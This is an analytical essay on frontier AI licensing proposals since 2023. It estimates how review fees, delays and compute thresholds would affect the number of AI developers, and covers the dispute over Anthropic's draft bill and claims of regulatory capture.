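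Reactors are also easy to police, because a government can see one under construction and its fuel is hard to obtain. Drug companies need doctors, pharmacies and insurers, who rarely prescribe, sell or cover unapproved drugs. But an AI developer can train a model in an ordinary data centre abroad, and once it publishes the weights, anyone can copy them. Under the same legal standard, an AI licence would probably leave more unlicensed producers than reactor or drug approval does.

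Costs have also moved in opposite directions, rising for new drugs and reactors but falling for AI models of a given capability. *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency* (Scannell et al., 2012) found that the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950. American reactors also became more expensive as the industry gained experience. In both industries, rising costs helped keep newcomers out regardless of what regulators did. In AI, cheaper chips and algorithms that become three times as efficient each year would cut the cost of matching a model trained today with 10²⁶ FLOP from $205 million to about $3.5 million in three years.

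If a regulator charged as much to review such a model as the NRC charges for a reactor, the $6.6 million fee would be about 3% of the training cost today and nearly twice the cost of training an equivalent model three years later, so it would deter small developers more each year. But the later training run would take only about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below every threshold now in force, so its developer would have to apply only if the threshold had also fallen. Reactor and drug regulators have never faced this problem, because a reactor or a drug needs approval however little it costs to make.

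Demand also differs. Reactor vendors left the business because their customers stopped buying, while AI companies can hardly get enough chips to serve theirs. The fall in the number of vendors after the 1970s is therefore a poor guide to how a licence would affect a growing industry. The start-ups that have appeared since demand for nuclear power recovered are probably a better guide.

Finally, the FDA can ask for a trial that measures whether patients recover, and the NRC can check a reactor against decades of engineering data. *Certified Safe*, which favours requiring approval for frontier AI, says that two of the main obstacles are the lack of a complete list of safety requirements and the lack of reliable experiments to test each one. Without such tests, an AI regulator would have to rely much more on its own judgement. The number of developers approved would then depend on who ran the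 agency, as it has with bank charters.

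## Would an AI licence limit the number of developers, or shut out only the smaller ones?

None of the main AI licensing proposals since 2023 would cap the number of developers. Most would license any company that meets a safety standard, so the number would depend on how strict the standard is, how long approval takes and who can afford to wait. Fees and paperwork would rarely stop a company that can pay for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. They could stop some companies training at 10²⁵ FLOP, and long delays could stop companies at either scale.

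### Licensing proposals since 2023

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that a new federal agency should license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and withdraw the licence from companies that broke its safety rules. He also asked senators not to burden small companies and open-source projects. Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, proposed a similar licence that month and another for the data centres where such models run. Neither company suggested a maximum number of licences.

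The subcommittee's leaders, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, published their own framework in September 2023. An independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and could audit applicants. Licence holders would have to manage risks, test models before release and report incidents. The framework set no limit on the number of licences and no compute threshold in FLOP. If regulators had permanently set the threshold at GPT-4's abilities, many more companies would now need a licence, since DeepSeek's R1 outperformed GPT-4 with about a fifth of the compute.

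Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, discussed licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) as one way to enforce safety standards. They were more confident about licensing the release of models than their training, but thought training licences might be needed if a model could do harm before release. *Certified Safe* proposes both, requiring approval before a large training run and again before deployment. As with reactor permits, only the first approval could stop a company from building a dangerous model.

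Under Belfield's scheme, an international agency would certify each country's rules for frontier AI, and countries without certified rules could not import advanced chips. A company's chance of becoming a frontier developer would then depend partly on whether its government's rules were certified. The scheme would limit the number of countries with frontier developers more directly than the number of developers within each country.

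The bills of 2025 and 2026, including the MONITOR Act, also set no limit on the number of developers. Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill would require federal testing and fine violators at least $1 million a day. A year of violations would cost more than a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP does now, so most companies could not treat the fine as an ordinary expense.

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI models, like aircraft, pass technical inspections before release, and that a government agency be able to block or withdraw them, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Aviation law doesn't limit the number of aircraft makers either, though two companies build most of the world's large passenger jets.

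### Waiting for approval

An understaffed AI regulator could limit the number of licences in practice, as the OCC's backlog may do for banks. If reviewing a model took as much work as reviewing an advanced reactor, about 18,000 staff hours, each model would occupy roughly ten people for a year. Kumar and Manning's forecast implies about 48 new models above 10²⁵ FLOP in 2028, which would then need around 480 reviewers. An agency with 100 reviewers could approve about ten models a year, fewer than developers announced in the first half of 2025.

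Established companies would file most of the applications, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list. A newcomer could therefore wait a long time while the agency reviews its competitors' minor upgrades. The agency could reduce the delay by reviewing one model per company at a time. Reviewing a model may also take far less work than reviewing a reactor, and the current American scheme for voluntary testing gives the government only 30 days.

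Waiting for a licence can cost a developer much more than the review itself. A newcomer that has rented 32,000 H100s for a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP pays about $68 million a month at the November 2026 price, whether or not it has permission to start. Each month's rent is ten times the average cost of a reactor review. Google could use idle chips to serve its customers, but a newcomer without customers would have to sublet its chips, use them for smaller experiments, or postpone the rental and risk finding none available after approval.

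A finished model also loses value while its developer waits for approval. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a competitor can match the model with 58% of its training compute after six months, and with 23% after 16 months, the average length of those reactor reviews. If every developer waits equally long, none falls behind a licensed rival, but developers outside the regime gain on all of them. An incumbent can sell its older, approved models in the meantime, while a start-up may have nothing to sell.

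### What complying costs

Official cost estimates for the frontier laws are scarce. When the Commerce Department proposed its reporting rule in September 2024, it expected the rule to affect at most 15 companies and their reports to take about 5,000 hours a year in total. If 15 companies shared the work equally, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or $50,000 at an assumed $150 an hour. The proposed rule covered only reporting, not outside audits or risk plans.

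A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that setting up a quality-management system under the AI Act would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The study covered high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, and predates the EU's rules for general-purpose models. Meeting the safety part of the EU's code of practice probably costs more, because it includes testing for dangerous capabilities and protecting the model's weights. The leading companies already do much of that work, so their extra cost is smaller than the total.

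The next table therefore uses four round cost levels. The second assumes five compliance staff at $400,000 each. The third is based on the $6.6 million cost of a reactor review, and the fourth on a tenth of what NuScale spent preparing its first application. At the November price of an H100, a final training run costs $20.5 million at 10²⁵ FLOP and $205 million at 10²⁶.

To estimate how many developers a cost *F* would exclude, suppose budgets follow the same power law as before and each developer must pay *F* on top of the run's cost *C*. Of the developers that can afford the run alone, the share that can afford both is (1 + *F*/*C*)^(−*α*), with *α* between 0.5 and 0.8.

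| Cost of complying | Compared with a run of 10²⁵ | Compared with a run of 10²⁶ | Developers priced out at 10²⁵ | Developers priced out at 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 (reports) | 0.2% | 0.02% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| $2 million (staff) | 10% | 1% | 5–7% | Under 1% |
| $6.6 million (an outside review) | 32% | 3% | 13–20% | 2–3% |
| $50 million (a demanding licence) | 244% | 24% | 46–63% | 10–16% |

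These percentages are probably too high for developers that run many experiments, because the final run makes up less than half of their compute spending. They are too low for a company that needs several reviews a year.

If a cost starts to influence the decision to enter once it reaches a tenth of what the final run costs, a $2 million cost matters to developers that spend less than $20 million on the run, and a $6.6 million cost to those that spend less than $66 million, which buys about 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A $50 million licence matters to developers that spend up to $500 million, which buys 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The duties in California's law are therefore very unlikely to decide whether any developer crosses 10²⁶ FLOP, but an expensive licence at the European threshold could decide whether about half of the developers that could otherwise afford the run go ahead with it.

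If computation per dollar rises 1.3-fold a year, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP will cost $5.5 million in five years. Between a third and nearly half of the developers able to pay for that run would then be unable to afford a $6.6 million review as well. The review would exclude the poorest of these developers and so slow the growth in the number above a fixed compute threshold.

### Just below the bar

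A company far below the compute threshold pays none of these costs, so licensing does not crush small developers in general. A start-up that spends $1 million on training has the same legal position with or without the licence. Licensing affects companies about to cross the threshold, such as one planning a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the European threshold is 10²⁵.

That company can halve the training run and avoid the duties altogether. If algorithmic progress is threefold a year, it would wait less than eight months before a run of 10²⁵ FLOP could produce the model it had planned. That is a long delay for a company in a close race with OpenAI, but it may be worthwhile for one selling a cheaper model a year behind the frontier, especially if a licence would cost $50 million.

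### The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

The argument about small companies returned in October 2026, when Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who confirmed the draft and said it represented the proposals in the company's June framework.

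*Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page draft, last edited on 29 September, that leaves the findings section and some penalties blank. The draft defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, including those used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes after the original run. Anyone in interstate or foreign commerce who has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer. A second tier has a revenue threshold of $500 million.

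The draft would require outside evaluations every 180 days and make the Commerce Department the regulator, but developers would not need a licence. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control, on the scale that California's law calls catastrophic. The first suspension would last 45 days.

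David Sacks, until recently an AI adviser to President Trump, objected the day after Politico's report. In a post quoted by 24/7 Wall St., he conceded that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he put the leading models at about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and argued that richer laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than small ones.

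Sacks is roughly right about how far the threshold is below the largest training runs. The largest publicly known run used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 50 times the threshold, and the leading companies may well have done larger ones in secret. But a developer with far less compute can be only a few months behind in capability, as Moonshot was with Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a threshold set at the compute of the leading models would miss the developers best placed to copy them.

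His prediction about Silicon Valley is much too strong for this decade if the bill covers only companies that train their own models. The forecasts imply 35 to 60 developers above 10²⁵ FLOP worldwide by the end of 2028, while Silicon Valley has thousands of start-ups. The number of developers keeps growing under a fixed threshold, so his "eventually" could still prove true.

The definition could also reach further because it adds the compute of later fine-tuning to that of the original run. If a start-up that fine-tunes someone else's open-weight model counts as having trained the result, it could become a frontier developer after spending a few thousand dollars. Sacks would then be much closer to the truth, because many start-ups adapt models this way. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally counts as its provider only if the change uses more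 than a third of the original training compute. Anthropic's draft would need a similar rule.

The revenue test resolves much of the objection about costs. According to Rijo's summary, the safety plans, incident reports and outside evaluations apply to "the biggest AI labs". Two evaluations a year at $6.6 million each would take 2.6% of the revenue of a company with $500 million in sales. For a small company whose one run cost $20.5 million, the same evaluations would cost nearly two thirds as much as the run, so limiting them to the upper tier matters a great deal. EconoTimes' account of Sacks's November remarks doesn't mention the revenue test.

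In its June framework, Anthropic says that the revenue and spending tests are meant to limit the rules to very large developers, and that a government agency should review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic also accepts that dangerous models may come to need less compute, in which case a threshold based on capabilities may make sense. This is the opposite of Sacks's concern, because it is a reason to lower or replace the compute threshold.

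Under the framework, a company that has trained a model above 10²⁵ FLOP but has little revenue and a small research budget has no obligations. The draft still treats it as a frontier developer, even if its duties are light. *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (陈, 2026), a commentary from the Chinese business site Huxiu, applies the framework's tests and finds that five companies meet them: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. That count is too low, because Nvidia, ByteDance and Huawei have also trained models at that scale and have the revenue or research budgets to qualify. The commentary also argues that established companies would adapt to the rules most cheaply, while later entrants would have to pay heavily to join them.

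Most of the other criticism came from people who wanted a stronger bill. Hashim (2026) objects in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that evaluators could certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would license them. Under the bill, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. If he is right, the evaluations would do little to improve safety or to keep start-ups out. The predictions of critics who call the bill too weak are hard to reconcile with those of critics who call it a barrier to entry.

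Anthropic's fullest public reply came from Anthony Cimino, who leads its work with the federal government. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces it with objections. Cimino described the draft as a translation of the framework into legal language for a few congressional offices. He sorted the criticism into four points, which did not include the 10²⁵ bar: the override of state laws, the power to block models, the harm thresholds and how the law would be updated. He said it was probably time to re-evaluate the harm thresholds. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company promised to rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

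Anthropic has answered critics who think its bill is too weak more directly than it has answered Sacks. The simplest concession to him would be to keep the bill's thresholds but state that companies below the revenue test have no duties beyond basic reporting, and that fine-tuning someone else's model doesn't make a company a frontier developer.

### Do the leading companies want licences to protect themselves?

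In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in 1983 that a company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs by more. An expensive licence could benefit OpenAI or Google in this way, because each can spread the cost over far more customers than a newcomer can.

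Guha and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), apply this worry to AI. They argue that regulators may lack the knowledge to judge applications, that licensing can entrench incumbents, and that a policy can end up serving a different aim from the one its supporters intended. The first two problems reinforce each other, because an agency without good tests has to rely on the companies that know the technology best, and those companies compete with the applicants.

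The companies' behaviour since 2023 fits the accusation poorly. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, California's strongest AI bill. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them and then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for a licensing agency in 2023, but two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". If licences were an obvious way to keep out competitors, the companies with the most to lose from competition should have supported them more consistently.

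The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic disagrees with Google and OpenAI over a Massachusetts proposal to make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months. At $6.6 million each, three evaluations a year would cost about $20 million, which would be trivial for any of these companies but a serious expense for a start-up. If the three companies mainly wanted to raise their rivals' costs, they would have little reason to disagree about the proposal.

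Opposition to one bill is limited evidence, though, because a company may resist a law with strict liability and still welcome a mild one that it helped to write. OpenAI published its own governance proposal in 2026, eight days before Anthropic's framework. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI's proposal specifies the override of state laws in far more detail than the threshold definitions or the institutions that would assess models. If OpenAI's main aim were to exclude smaller rivals, it would presumably have defined the threshold more carefully. It seems more interested in having one set of rules instead of fifty.

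Anthropic's draft gives a similar impression. Its strongest protections limit what the government can do to a company already above the threshold. Only a court could suspend a model, the court would not have to defer to the Commerce Department, and states could not impose their own suspensions on catastrophic-risk grounds. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks Anthropic fears enforcement against itself more than weak enforcement against everyone. The Commerce Department had forced two of Anthropic's models offline in June. These protections are self-interested, but a newcomer above the threshold would get them too.

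The cost estimates also suggest that, with 10 to 30 developers above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028, a $6.6 million review would exclude fewer than one of them, and a $50 million licence between one and five. To keep out more competitors than that, incumbents would need a slow agency, or one with wide discretion over whom to trust. Bank regulators had that kind of discretion when they asked founders for far more capital than the law required. The danger of capture is therefore greatest in schemes with vague standards, and a clear test with a deadline would remove much of it.

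### Who would remain?

| Design | Who would probably remain above the bar |
|---|---|
| Duties without a licence, as in California's law or Anthropic's draft | Almost everyone who can pay for the run |
| Open licence with clear tests and a short deadline | Almost everyone at 10²⁶; fewer small companies at 10²⁵ |
| Open licence with slow or discretionary approval | Rich companies, and those the agency already trusts |
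| Approval only before release, as in the MONITOR Act | Licensed sellers, plus any company that trains models for its own use |
| Chip access tied to oversight, as Belfield proposes | Companies in countries whose rules pass inspection |
| Fixed number of licences | The licence holders |
| One joint project | The participating governments and their chosen companies |

The second and third designs could have identical wording in the statute. They differ in the agency's budget, its deadlines and whether it has reliable safety tests. Under the FDA's rules for new drugs from 1938, the agency had 60 days to decide, and a drug was approved by default if it missed the deadline. An agency with rules like these will admit more companies than one that can wait. Approval by default would be reckless for a model that might cause a failure that can't be corrected, so a cautious government would probably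 choose the slower design and accept that it favours richer companies.

Chip controls could shut out wealthy companies as well as poor ones. A large company in a country without certified rules would lose access to new chips, while a start-up in a certified country could rent them. A government that trains its own models is also a developer, and it is the applicant least likely to be denied a licence. Similarly, a joint project between governments would remove private competitors, but any government outside it could still start its own.

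Only a fixed number of licences would keep the number of legal developers at five even as costs fell, and which five companies got them would depend on how the licences were allocated. In an auction, the richest bidders would win. If officials chose by safety record, today's leaders would win, because a company that has never trained a frontier model has no record. A lottery among qualified applicants would give newcomers a fair chance, but it could give a licence to a company with no frontier experience and take one from a company that had operated safely for years.
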